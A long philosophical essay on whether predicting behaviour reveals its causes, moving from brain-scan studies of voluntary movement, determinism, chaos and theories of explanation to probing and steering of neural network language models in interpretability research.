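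A build-up of neural activity that comes before most movements may still predict movement poorly. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues, in *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, compare it to the weight people gain before going on a diet. Most dieters have gained weight beforehand, but plenty of people gain weight and don't diet. Similarly, P(build-up | movement) can be high while P(movement | build-up) is low, and we can't estimate the second probability by averaging only the recordings that end in a movement.

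To estimate how predictive the build-up is, the researchers showed 15 people nature photographs. In some trials a person pressed a button to move to the next picture, and in others the picture changed by itself after a similar wait. The build-up appeared in the average recording as usual, but a program trained to tell the two kinds of trial apart did little better than chance until about a tenth of a second before the press. When the researchers instead compared the moments before a press with an earlier part of the same trial, as previous studies had done, the program seemed to succeed at least a second earlier. It also seemed to succeed on artificial noise that contained no early signal. Brain activity changes slowly, so two moments a few seconds apart tend to differ whether or not a movement is coming.

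This is a strong objection to earlier claims about predicting when people will move. It applies less directly to Soon and colleagues' main result, because their program compared left presses with right presses, and people moved in both cases. A 2025 preprint, *A brain-wide, trial- and time-dependent deterministic drive for self-initiated action decisions*, also provides evidence against the objection. It reports that recordings from individual neurons in eight areas of the mouse brain predicted the timing of the animals' actions up to several seconds ahead. Electrodes on a person's scalp may miss such signals.

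The accumulator model is not the only one that fits the human data. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) acknowledge that a steady climb whose slope varies randomly between trials would produce a similar average. In their experiment, a sound was the signal to stop, and people then said whether they had been preparing to move. The researchers excluded trials in which people pressed the button because they could not stop in time. In the remaining trials, the build-up before the sound was no greater when people said they had been preparing than when they said they had not.

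### How much should a success change our minds?

Bryan Caplan, who believes that choices are uncaused, accepts that successful prediction of a person's choices counts against his view to some extent. In a 2021 post on the economics blog Econlib, he wrote that the probability of determinism "should at least slightly rise as predictability goes up". By Bayes' rule, how much it should rise depends on how likely the successful prediction would be if determinism were true and how likely it would be otherwise.

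Say that we start by giving determinism a probability of 0.5. We think there is a 0.9 chance of predicting the person's choices this well if determinism is true, and a 0.6 chance if it is false. After the success, the probability of determinism is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6

How strongly a successful prediction supports determinism depends entirely on how likely that success would be under determinism and under free will, and Caplan has good reason to put these two likelihoods closer together. In an earlier post on Econlib, he says that free will concerns what people could do, not what anyone can predict. You can be overwhelmingly certain that he won't shave his head tomorrow, but he still could. If free people are usually this predictable, a successful prediction is about as likely under either hypothesis and should hardly change the probability of determinism.

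Later successes in a run of predictions also give less evidence for determinism than the first. Once the neighbours have seen the man go out every day for a year, they expect him to go out tomorrow whatever they think about free will. The tenth success in a row is much less surprising than the first, so it should change their minds much less. Multiplying the odds on determinism by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 for each of ten successes would ignore this and raise the odds from even to about 58 to 1.

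Causes may influence a choice without determining it. Suppose we give a probability of one third each to the hypotheses that the man's choices are determined, caused but undetermined, and uncaused. If a successful prediction has a probability of 0.9 under each of the first two hypotheses and 0.6 under the third, a success raises the probability of each of the first two to 0.375 and lowers that of the third to 0.25. The success is then evidence that the choices have causes, but not evidence about whether those causes determine them.

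### Twins who turn out differently

If a success raises the probability of determinism, a failure has to lower it. In the first calculation, a failure would have had a 0.1 chance under determinism and a 0.4 chance otherwise, so it would have reduced the probability of determinism from 0.5 to 0.2. Caplan uses this kind of reasoning in his earlier post. Researchers who study twins and adopted children divide the variation in people's behaviour into three parts. By his account, genes typically explain 40 to 50 per cent of it, the family environment that siblings share explains up to 10 per cent, and the "non-shared environment" explains about half. The last category contains everything that is left over. Caplan says that if people had free will, its effects would appear there, and that the harder it is to account for choices by genes and measurable surroundings, the stronger the case for free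 will. (He adds that this is not his main reason for believing in it.)

Sanchez (2009), in *Unpersuasive Arguments for Free Will*, replied that nobody could predict the exact second next Tuesday when the sun will come out from behind a cloud over his house, but this doesn't make anyone more inclined to think the weather has free will. Brains are so complicated and so sensitive to small disturbances that we should expect to predict behaviour badly even if it has ordinary causes.

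In Bayesian terms, Sanchez is saying that a determinist also expects a large remainder. If the probability of such a remainder is 0.95 on Caplan's view and 0.9 on the determinist's, finding one lowers the probability of determinism only from 0.5 to about 0.49. The remainder also includes much that has nothing to do with choice, such as illnesses, accidents, different friends and measurement errors. It would also leave out some free choices. If twins both freely chose to be honest every day of their lives, those choices would add nothing to the differences between them.

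In *Including or Excluding Free Will*, the philosopher and psychologist Jason Runyan notes that predictions made seconds ahead in the brain-scan studies are wrong around 41 per cent of the time. He says that when the best model of a system gives only probabilities, either the model leaves out a cause, or nothing fixes in advance what the system will do, or both. He suggests that the missing cause may be the person, acting as a whole. That is possible, but the missing causes could equally be ordinary events in the brain, because a scanner that measures blood flow every two seconds misses nearly everything that individual neurons do.

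### How small errors grow

Sanchez's point about small disturbances does not depend on brains being complicated, because some very simple systems are also impossible to predict for long. One such system repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1, dropping the whole number if the result is 1 or more. Starting from 0.3, it produces 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. Each number completely determines the next, and changing one would change the numbers after it.

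Now suppose that a forecaster knows the starting number to within 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in ten billion. Doubling the number also doubles the error, so after 33 steps it has grown to

10⁻¹⁰ × 2³³ ≈ 0.86

This is nearly the whole range between 0 and 1, so the forecast is now useless. Measuring the starting number twice as accurately would extend the forecast by only one step, and extending it by another 33 steps would require a measurement about ten billion times more accurate. Mathematicians call this sensitivity to small differences chaos.

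Colliding billiard balls behave similarly, and after a few collisions even tiny outside influences matter. The physicist Michael Berry estimated this effect in 1978, and he is usually quoted as saying that by the ninth collision, a forecaster would have to allow for the gravitational pull of someone standing beside the table.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Imagine a ball with a radius of 2.9 centimetres that moves at 2 metres a second and bounces off a series of identical fixed balls a metre apart, without slowing down. A 70-kilogram person standing a metre to one side accelerates it sideways by about 5 × 10⁻⁹ metres per second squared. By the first collision, half a second later, this has turned its path by about 10⁻⁹ radians. The ball therefore strikes the next one very slightly off the expected point, and because the surface is curved, the bounce magnifies the error. The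 magnification is roughly the distance between the balls divided by their radius, or 1 / 0.029 ≈ 35. After five collisions, the error in direction is about

10⁻⁹ × 35⁵ ≈ 0.05 radians

Over the next metre, this puts the ball about 5 centimetres off course, nearly the width of a ball, so it could easily miss its next target. If the fixed balls were only 30 centimetres apart, each bounce would magnify the error about ten times instead of 35, and the forecast would last about nine collisions.

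Each of these collisions has causes on all the main accounts of causation. An interventionist would count the bystander's position as one of those causes, since moving the bystander would change where the ball ends up. The forecaster fails because too many things affect the outcome, including some too small to measure. So failing to predict an event is very weak evidence that nothing caused it.

In *Voluntary Motion, Biological Computation, and Free Will*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1994) argues that we can't directly tell whether an unstable human action has causes that determine it or is partly undetermined. He thought we could never get decisive evidence either way. The doubling rule shows why this is plausible. If we write "left" whenever the number is below 0.5 and "right" otherwise, then for almost every starting number the list has the same statistical properties as a series of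 fair coin tosses. Someone who saw only the list could not tell whether a fixed rule or pure chance had produced it.

How predictable an action is also depends on how we describe it. In Suppes's example, he knows that his wife is going to the nearest grocery shop for milk and bread, so he can predict to within a metre or so where she will stop. But nobody could calculate her exact path from physics, because traffic and red lights affect it and she continually corrects her course by looking where she is going. Only the destination is predictable, even though it and the path belong to the same trip and have the same causes.

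### Telling people what they will do

Caplan has another argument from failed prediction, which doesn't depend on how much anyone can measure. He imagines that neurophysiologists find an equation that predicts everything we do, including how we will react to hearing its predictions. If it predicts that you will now raise your arm, he thinks you could surely prove it wrong by keeping your arm down. He concludes that if you can falsify any prediction about your arm, even one based on complete knowledge of the particles in your body, your mind must be free.

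A simple machine can do the same thing. Suppose a lamp is wired to a keypad with two keys, "on" and "off". If a forecaster presses "on", the circuit keeps the lamp dark, and if they press "off", it lights the lamp. No forecast entered on the keypad can come true, yet the circuit and the key press together cause everything the lamp does. Sanchez makes the same reply with a short computer program that prompts the user to predict whether its next output will be zero or one, then prints the other. He can easily predict the output once he knows what the user has typed, but any prediction he enters into the program himself will be wrong. He says that, by Caplan's logic, his modest programming skills would be enough to create a machine with free will.

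In the 1995 email discussion that also included Sides, Michael Huemer pointed out where the argument goes wrong. The laws of nature might completely determine that Caplan will refuse to raise his hand if you tell him he will raise it, and that he will raise it if you tell him he won't. But nobody can say which will happen without first knowing what Caplan will hear, because the announcement is one of the causes of what he does. A forecaster who kept the prediction in a sealed envelope could be right every time.

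Caplan might object that someone built the lamp to go against predictions, whereas he can decide whether to cooperate. Perhaps he can, but the thought experiment shows only that he could act against a prediction if he wanted to, and something could still have caused him to want to.

Forecasters who have to announce their predictions can sometimes still be accurate by giving probabilities. Suppose the keypad accepts any probability p that the lamp will light, and the circuit then lights it with probability 1 − p. A forecast of 0.9 will be badly wrong, because the lamp will light only a tenth of the time, but a forecast of 0.5 will be right, because it will light half the time. This works because the circuit's response changes smoothly with p. A circuit that always lit the lamp when p was 0.5 or less, and never did otherwise, would make every announced probability wrong. Even where 0.5 is accurate,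 it doesn't help anyone guess what the lamp will do next.

### Predictable in principle

Some people would say that chaotic collisions and contrary lamps are still predictable in principle. They usually have in mind something like the intelligence Laplace imagined, which knows the position of everything in the universe and all the forces acting on it, and can calculate the whole future from them. It makes no measurement errors, so chaos wouldn't stop it from predicting the collisions. It could predict the contrary lamp only if its forecast wasn't entered on the keypad.

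Even this intelligence could not predict every caused event with certainty unless determinism were true. Anscombe argued that causes need not determine their effects. If she was right, the intelligence could give only a probability for some caused events, such as the explosion of the bomb wired to a Geiger counter.

All caused events are predictable only if determinism is true and "predictable" means predictable by a forecaster who has perfect information and unlimited powers of calculation, and who does not reveal the prediction. In the ordinary sense, which depends on the information somebody actually has, many caused events are unpredictable. A barometer's needle predicts a storm without causing it, and a bystander's gravitational pull affects a billiard ball without helping anyone predict its path, so neither prediction nor causation implies the other. The successes and failures of forecasters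 have not settled the strong claim that some predictable events have no cause at all.

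## Does a correct forecast explain what an agent did?

When the neighbours correctly predict that the half-past-three walker will go out, they may feel that they have also explained why he went. One influential theory of explanation comes close to supporting them. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) argued in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* that explanations and predictions have the same logical form. Both derive a description of an event from general laws and statements about the conditions in which the event occurs. For example, when someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass tube first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms up too, and expands more than the glass. Anyone who knew these laws, and knew that the thermometer was about to go into hot water, could have predicted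 the drop and the rise.

Hempel and Oppenheim held that explaining and predicting differ only in what we know when we start. We explain an event when we know it happened and then find laws and conditions that imply it, and we predict it when we derive it from such laws and conditions before it happens. They concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. By this standard, "the car overturned because a tyre burst" is incomplete, since cars with burst tyres often stay upright.

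Hempel and Oppenheim's thesis implies that every adequate explanation could have been a prediction and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. Hempel continued to defend the first claim but came to regard the second as open to question. Critics found counterexamples to both.

### The flagpole and the patient with paresis

Suppose a vertical flagpole stands on level ground. If its height is h, its shadow has length s, and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, then

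h = s × tan θ

When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a pole and its shadow are the same length, so we can infer from a 10-metre shadow that the pole is 10 metres high. The inference relies on a law, that light travels in straight lines, and on true statements about the sun and the shadow. It therefore meets Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements for an explanation, but nobody would say that the shadow explains why the pole is 10 metres high. If we instead calculate the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, the height does explain the length.

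According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, an obvious diagnosis is that the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse. If someone saws 2 metres off the top, the shadow shrinks to 8 metres. If the sun sinks to 30 degrees, the shadow grows to about 17 metres but the pole's height doesn't change. Hempel could not easily adopt this diagnosis, because he wanted to explain causation in terms of laws, and the law about light supports the inference in both directions. He would have the same trouble with a perfectly reliable barometer, which would let us derive the storm without explaining it.

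In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the claim that whatever explains an event could also have been used to predict it. His example was paresis, a form of late-stage syphilis that damages the brain. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, and about three quarters of them never do. A doctor who learns that a patient with paresis had untreated syphilis seems to have found the explanation. Yet if she had known about the syphilis beforehand, she should have predicted that the patient would not develop paresis.

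Hempel replied that syphilis alone does not explain the paresis. If it did, buying a ticket would explain why a man won the Irish sweepstake. This reply is fair if we want to know why this patient developed paresis when three others with syphilis did not. But if we want to know why he developed it when his brother, who did not have syphilis, stayed healthy, then syphilis is a good answer. In the same way, the ticket is a good answer if we want to know why the man won and his brother, who never bought one, did not.

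Wesley Salmon dropped the requirement that an explanation make the event probable. In his 1971 model, an explanation lists the factors that change the event's probability and gives the resulting probability, however low. Untreated syphilis raises the probability of paresis from 0 to about 0.25, so it helps to explain the disease. Salmon accepted the odd consequence that the same facts can explain why one patient develops paresis and why another doesn't. We should expect this if, as Anscombe argued, causes need not guarantee their effects.

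### Having a reason and acting on it

In a story that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen published in 1980, a man builds a tower just high enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace. The shadow seems to explain the tower's height, but the height doesn't depend on the future shadow, since the man might have died before he finished building. Hempel and Oppenheim had already given the natural account of such cases. Before a person acts, he has a desire for some result and a belief about how to get it, and these belong among the conditions from which we derive the action. They therefore saw no difference in form between explaining an action by its motives and explaining the movement of mercury by heat.

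They did warn that people can easily invent motives after the event. If the residents of a heavily bombed town lose heart, we feel we understand them, but we would feel the same if they became defiant. If a motive fits either outcome, we couldn't have used it to predict the one that occurred.

But someone can predict an action from a motive the person really has and still be wrong about why he acts. Suppose the walker likes the light at half past three, and his doctor has also told him to walk every day. A neighbour who knows only about the doctor's advice predicts that he will go out, and he does. But he goes for the light and hasn't thought about the advice for months.

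A person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without doing it for that reason. Donald Davidson built an argument on this possibility in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). He took a reason to consist of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that a particular action is of that kind. According to Davidson, the reason a person acted on differs from one he merely had in that he acted because of it, and we have no better account of this "because" than that the reason caused the action.

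Other philosophers had denied that reasons are causes. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe described a man who is moving his arm up and down to pump water into the tank of a house, knowing that someone has poisoned the water. If we ask why he is moving his arm, and keep asking why, he may say that he is pumping, then that he is filling the tank, and then that he is poisoning the people inside. Each answer describes the same action more broadly and shows more of its purpose. He doesn't mention an earlier event that made his arm move, and he can give these answers without observing himself as a neighbour would.

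A. I. Melden's *Free Action* (1961) added an argument based on Hume's view of causation. A cause must be distinct from its effect, so we should be able to describe either without mentioning the other. But we cannot say what the walker intends without mentioning the walk, so Melden concluded that an intention cannot cause the intended action. Davidson's reply, that only the descriptions are logically connected, seems decisive. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, but what "the cause of the fire" refers to, perhaps a dropped match, still caused the fire.

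Critics also objected that nobody knows any strict law connecting reasons with actions. Scriven had made a similar point about ordinary causes, arguing that we can explain an ink stain by saying that someone's knee hit the desk, although we know no law about knees and ink. Hempel answered that the explanation still implies that some law connects the two events. Davidson agreed, but he thought the law behind an action probably wouldn't mention reasons and might instead describe the brain. On his view, we can therefore know that a man's reasons caused his walk even if we could not have predicted the walk from them.

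A better objection comes from a case that Davidson himself described in 1973. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would do it. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They cause him to let go, but he does not let go for that reason, or even intentionally. The reason has to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying what that way is.

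Later opponents of causal theories, such as George Wilson and Scott Sehon, explain an action by the goal towards which the person directs it. Defenders of Davidson ask what makes it true that the walker directs his walk at enjoying the light instead of at following his doctor's advice. Sehon appeals to what the walker would have done in other circumstances. If he would have stayed in on a dull afternoon, we have reason to think that he went for the light. But on the interventionist account, if removing the man's liking for the light would keep him at home, the liking is a cause of his walk, so Sehon has conceded most of what Davidson wanted. Sehon could reply that the man's goal explains both the walk and the facts about what he would have done, and that calling the goal a cause adds nothing. The two sides would then disagree mainly about what counts as a cause.

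The neighbours can use such facts whichever side is right. They could ask the doctor to withdraw her advice and see whether the man still goes out. If he does, the advice was not necessary, though it might have been enough on its own to get him out when the light was poor.

### Predicting a chess player

People often predict each other without settling any of this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls their method the intentional stance, which means treating a system as having beliefs and goals and predicting that it will act sensibly on them. He contrasts it with predicting from physics, and with assuming that a system will work as designed, as we do with an alarm clock.

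To predict a chess player in this way, we assume that she is rational and work out what she ought to believe, given what she can see: where the pieces are, how they move, and that her opponent is attacking her queen. We then work out what she wants, which is presumably to win, and predict that she will make the move that best serves that goal if her beliefs are true. If only one move saves the queen and no other move is better, we can predict that move with confidence. In most positions, however, several moves look sensible, and a much weaker player trying to predict her choice may not notice the best one.

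The result of a game may be much easier to predict than its moves. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagines former world champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky could only guess either player's next move by looking for the best move himself, so he would make the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player affects only his forecast of who will win. Suppes could likewise predict where his wife would stop but not her exact path. In a similar example from Yudkowsky, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, and he can predict that they will arrive there without even knowing where in the city they started.

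One reader objected that we can also predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom of the machine, although we cannot predict its path and gravity isn't intelligent. But if we block the hole, the ball comes to rest somewhere else, whereas a driver who meets a closed road will look for another route. Another reader pointed out that a thermostat set to 20 degrees also reaches its target despite disturbances, and that nobody can predict when it will switch the heating on without knowing about the weather. Predictably reaching a target despite disturbances is therefore a sign of some process that corrects its course, which need not be anything like a human mind.

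There is also a way to forecast chess results that ignores beliefs and goals entirely. Chess organisations give players ratings based on past results. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the usual formula for the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The chess rating formula gives a player rated 400 points above their opponent an expected score of 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Someone who has never played chess could calculate this, so correctly predicting the winner is poor evidence that we understood what the players were thinking. If the organisers announced that the prize would go to the loser, the formula would still give the stronger player the higher expected score, but anyone who knew that the players wanted the money would expect them to play badly on purpose.

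### Causes, patterns or fictions

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argues that beliefs and goals are real in the way a pattern is, not as separate objects that a brain scientist could find inside the head. A set of data contains a pattern if we can describe the data more briefly than by listing every item, even if our description gets a few items wrong. In an earlier essay, he imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. When a stockbroker ordered shares, they could predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone keys, but they would fail to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

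Some descriptions in terms of beliefs and goals don't capture a pattern. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the universe and wants to stay there, but as Dennett points out, this doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't have predicted anyway.

But a real pattern need not be a cause. The positions of the billiard ball's shadow follow a very short formula, yet none of them causes the next. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, the philosopher Christian List makes the stronger claim that intentions cause actions. He is answering Jaegwon Kim, who argued that if the state of a person's brain is enough to make his arm move, there is nothing left for his intention to cause.

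List considers a passenger who asks one taxi driver to go to Victoria Station and, the next day, asks another to go to King's Cross. Both drivers understood the request and intended to carry it out, but describing their brains and cars in physical detail would not show that the journeys have this in common. List defines a cause as a factor that makes a systematic difference to its effect. If the first driver's neurons had fired slightly differently, he would probably still have intended to go to Victoria and would still have gone there. If he had not intended to, he would have gone somewhere else. List concludes that the intention is a cause of the journey and that the exact state of the brain is too detailed to be one.

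The argument that the intention is a cause is more persuasive than the argument that the brain state is not. A surgeon who put the driver's brain into a very different state could change his route, so on the usual interventionist account the brain state is a cause as well. The account also requires that an intervention on the intention not affect the route by another path, but nobody can change an intention without changing the brain, which might seem to provide such a path. Woodward has since adjusted his conditions to let an intervention change both variables together when one depends on the other in this way. Someone who accepts this adjustment can count the intention and the brain state as causes of the same journey, described in different degrees of detail.

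List raises the objection that the intention could still be just a convenient fiction. In *Decision theory presupposes free will* (List, 2024), he relies on the principle that if science cannot explain something without assuming that a thing exists, this is a good sign that the thing does exist. Universities and economies don't appear in physics either, and we do not call them fictions. He thinks we would have no idea where to begin explaining why some people vote for populist parties without treating voters as having beliefs and goals.

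Dennett's Martians would know where to begin if they only wanted to predict the votes. So the principle helps List only if their calculations would leave something unexplained, and he thinks they would. I put more weight on what happens when people's goals change. If offering money to the loser reliably makes strong players lose, their desire for the money makes a difference to how they play, and I find it hard to see what it would mean to call that desire a fiction.

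### Deciding what to do

A person who is choosing also has a view about what he will do, but he usually reaches it differently from an outside forecaster. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) compares predicting that you will lose a match with deciding to throw it. You predict a loss by looking for evidence that your opponent is better, but you decide to lose by considering what would be good about losing. Either way you expect to lose, but in the first case you have answered the question of whether you will lose, and in the second the question of whether to lose.

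Some philosophers think a person cannot properly deliberate about an action and predict it at the same time. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that someone choosing between several options must treat each of them as a serious possibility, and should not assign any of them a probability. His main argument uses a bet. Suppose a man would rather go for a walk than stay in, and someone offers him a ticket that pays £10 if he goes. He can buy the ticket and then go, so any price below £10 leaves him better off than going without it. A neighbour who gives the walk a probability of 0.99 should pay no more than £9.90.

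If the price the man is willing to pay measures his own probability, he is already certain that he will go out. Staying in is no longer a serious possibility for him, so he has nothing to decide. The same would be true of anyone who preferred one option to all the others, so principles of rational choice would never have any worse options to rule out. Levi concludes that the price does not measure a probability. He accepts that people can assign probabilities to their own options without contradicting themselves, but he thinks these probabilities are useless for working out which option is best.

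Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that a man with any doubt about whether he would go out might be wary of paying nearly £10 for the ticket. Levi answered that the man is choosing the ticket and the walk as a package. If he isn't sure he would carry out the package, he can't simply choose it.

Hieronymi holds that you can be certain what you will do and still have to decide to do it. Imagine that a close friend tells you that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgement completely. You may still have to think through a complicated decision, and as you come to see the reasons for adopting, you may become more impressed by how well she knows you. The adoption is certain only because you will decide on it. There is nothing to decide when the outcome doesn't depend on your decision, even if that outcome is uncertain. For example, a person with a 30 per cent chance of developing a genetic disease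 may be unable to affect that chance.

This example is a problem for Levi's claim that every option must remain a serious possibility. It is less of a problem for his claim that the probabilities are useless, since your friend's forecast doesn't tell you what is good about adopting. But a prediction about your later choices can affect what you should choose now. Hieronymi discusses the familiar case of Professor Procrastinate, who has good reason to write a review but knows that he will keep putting it off, so he would do better to decline the invitation. If he accepts it and then fails to write the review, he will have predicted his own behaviour correctly, but the prediction will not have been his reason for failing to write.

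### Umbrellas and rain dances

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer proposed a practical way to tell when a forecast is enough in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015). Someone who sees clouds and wonders whether to carry an umbrella needs to know how likely it is to rain. Someone who is thinking of paying for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. If X is the action, Y is the rain and π is the benefit, the effect of doing slightly more of X is

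dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The term ∂π/∂X is the direct benefit of the action for a given amount of rain. An umbrella is useful in a downpour and a nuisance in sunshine, so we have to forecast the rain, Y, to know how large this benefit is. The product on the right is the benefit that comes from changing the rain. It is zero for an umbrella, but it is the only benefit a rain dance is meant to have, and it depends on ∂Y/∂X, the effect of dancing on rain.

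If the dancers perform only when they see clouds, their dancing predicts rain much as a barometer does, and it could even be a good reason to carry an umbrella. But a farmer who pays them to dance under a clear sky won't make rain any more likely.

Kleinberg and colleagues also discuss hip and knee replacements. Recovery takes months, so an operation may bring little except pain to a patient who will die within the year. A doctor deciding whether to recommend one needs a good forecast of the patient's death but doesn't need to know what will cause it. She does need to know what the operation does to people's joints, just as the person with the umbrella relies on umbrellas keeping off rain.

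The same test applies to forecasts of what people will do. A friend who wants to find the walker at home can rely on the neighbours' record and call before half past three. But if the man is about to move house and his doctor wants him to keep walking every day, she needs to know whether he goes out because of the hall clock, the afternoon light or her own advice. If it is the clock, he might stop walking, because he may leave it behind when he moves.

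## If we can predict what an AI system will do, do we know why it does it?

We can predict what an AI system will do without knowing why it does it, just as the neighbours can use their record to predict when the walker will go out without knowing why he goes. But researchers can investigate an AI system far more directly than the neighbours can investigate him. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long series of calculations. Researchers can read any intermediate result, overwrite it, and let the calculation carry on. Unlike the neighbours, who can never repeat an afternoon, researchers can also run the same input twice, changing only one number the second time.

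Researchers often read a network's internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to pick out one piece of information, such as whether a sentence is true or what the network is about to answer. Soon and colleagues used a similar method on brain scans, but researchers can also change a network's activity and see whether its output changes.

### A perfect probe on an idle variable

Suppose a small network sorts pictures into circles and squares, and every circle in its training pictures is red and every square blue. Inside the network, variable A is 1 if the shape is round and 0 otherwise, and variable B is 1 if the shape is red and 0 otherwise. The network calculates

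score = w₁ × A + w₂ × B

and answers "circle" if the score is above 0.5. Suppose that after training w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0, and that B exists only because another part of the network uses it to name colours.

A and B agree on every training picture, so a probe that reads only B predicts the network's answer perfectly. Yet changing B does nothing to the answer. If half of the pictures are circles, then

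P("circle" | B = 1) = 1

P("circle" | do(B = 1)) = 0.5

B is like the barometer's needle, and the picture is the common cause of B and the answer. But the probe would have done just as well if the network did use B. Any two weights that add up to 1 give the same scores on the training pictures:

| Weights on A and B | Accuracy of a probe on B | Score for a red circle | Score after setting B to 0 | Score after setting A to 0 |
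|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

We can distinguish these three networks by setting B to 0, but not by watching them sort the training pictures or by probing B.

### Early tests of probes

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words in a large body of text. Each word of the input corresponds to a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which the network recalculates at each layer. In the late 2010s, researchers found that probes could recover a good deal of grammar from these lists, such as whether a word was a noun or a verb.

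Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether probes were finding grammar in the model or learning it themselves. They trained a small neural network as a probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, and it assigned words to 45 parts of speech with 97.3 per cent accuracy. They then gave each distinct word a random label, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which label went with which word. The same kind of probe still scored 92.8 per cent. A simpler probe, which only adds up weighted numbers, scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the random one. The simpler probe's success is therefore better evidence about ELMo, although it had memorised a fair amount too.

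*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) still uses this kind of control. It compares its probes with others trained on shuffled labels, and all 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels. Even then, a probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the property of interest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the example that a probe for part of speech may be detecting word frequency.

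A probe that passes these checks shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing information from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They trained a simple probe to find a property, erased the direction it used, and repeated this until no such probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. Because any damage might lower its accuracy, they also erased the same number of random directions for comparison.

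| Property | Accuracy of the probe | Word accuracy before | After erasing the property | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (detailed) | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (broad) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as a person or place | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

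BERT relied heavily on parts of speech. The probes also identified the starts and ends of phrases much more accurately than guessing, which was right about 59 per cent of the time, but erasing this information did no harm. Across all the properties tested, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT relied on the information.

The result about phrases is limited because BERT could see the word it had to predict, which made the task easy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7 per cent to 56.9, and erasing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2. Both drops were slightly larger than those from erasing random directions. They also erased the information late in the calculation, so earlier layers may already have used it.

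### Why the best predictor may be a poor control

More recent experiments often change a model's behaviour by steering, which means adding numbers to its internal activity while it runs. We can treat the activity at one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and steering pushes that point in some direction. A probe also defines a direction, through the weight it gives to each number in the activity. The direction that best detects truth need not be the best one to push along to make a model more truthful, as a small example shows.

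Suppose a layer contains just two numbers. The first is s + n, where s is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and n is noise that varies between statements and is unrelated to their truth. The second is n alone. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first recovers s exactly. It gives both numbers equal weight, although the second only helps to cancel the noise. Suppose also that the model's answer depends only on the first number. A push of length 1 along the probe's direction raises that number by 1/√2, or about 0.71. True and false statements differ on average only in the first number, so a push of length 1 along the difference between their averages raises it by 1. That difference is therefore the better direction for steering, although it makes a worse probe because it leaves the noise in.

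Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this pattern in three language models with 8 to 12 billion adjustable weights. They compared directions ranging from a noise-cancelling probe to the plain difference between averages. A big enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes, so they compared pushes that disturbed its predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. This helps meet one of Woodward's conditions, that an intervention should not affect the outcome by another path, but pushes matched on unrelated sentences may still disturb the task by different amounts.

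When given one true and one false answer at random, the best truth probes scored the true one higher 96 to 98 per cent of the time. But steering along their directions had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of steering along the difference between the averages for true and false answers. For positive and negative sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference between averages. Good probes in the same model may therefore steer well for one concept and poorly for another.

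A part of a network can also have a strong effect while revealing little to a probe. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) report the reverse in a network they trained to count black shapes on a grid. The network divides each picture into small patches and recalculates a list of numbers for each patch at every layer. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count with more than 90 per cent accuracy from the numbers for a patch containing a shape. But when they copied those numbers from a picture with two shapes into a run on a picture with one, the network still answered "one".

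In the middle layers, the same probe did much worse, yet copying the patch changed the answer from one to two. The shape in that patch was in both pictures, so the copied numbers must have contained some information about the other shape. Like each coin in Pearl's bell example, each of these patches affects the outcome but predicts it poorly by itself. The probe read one patch at a time, so one that read them all together might have done better. Huang and Chang found the same pattern in 20 pairs of pictures, but only in one small network with an artificial task.

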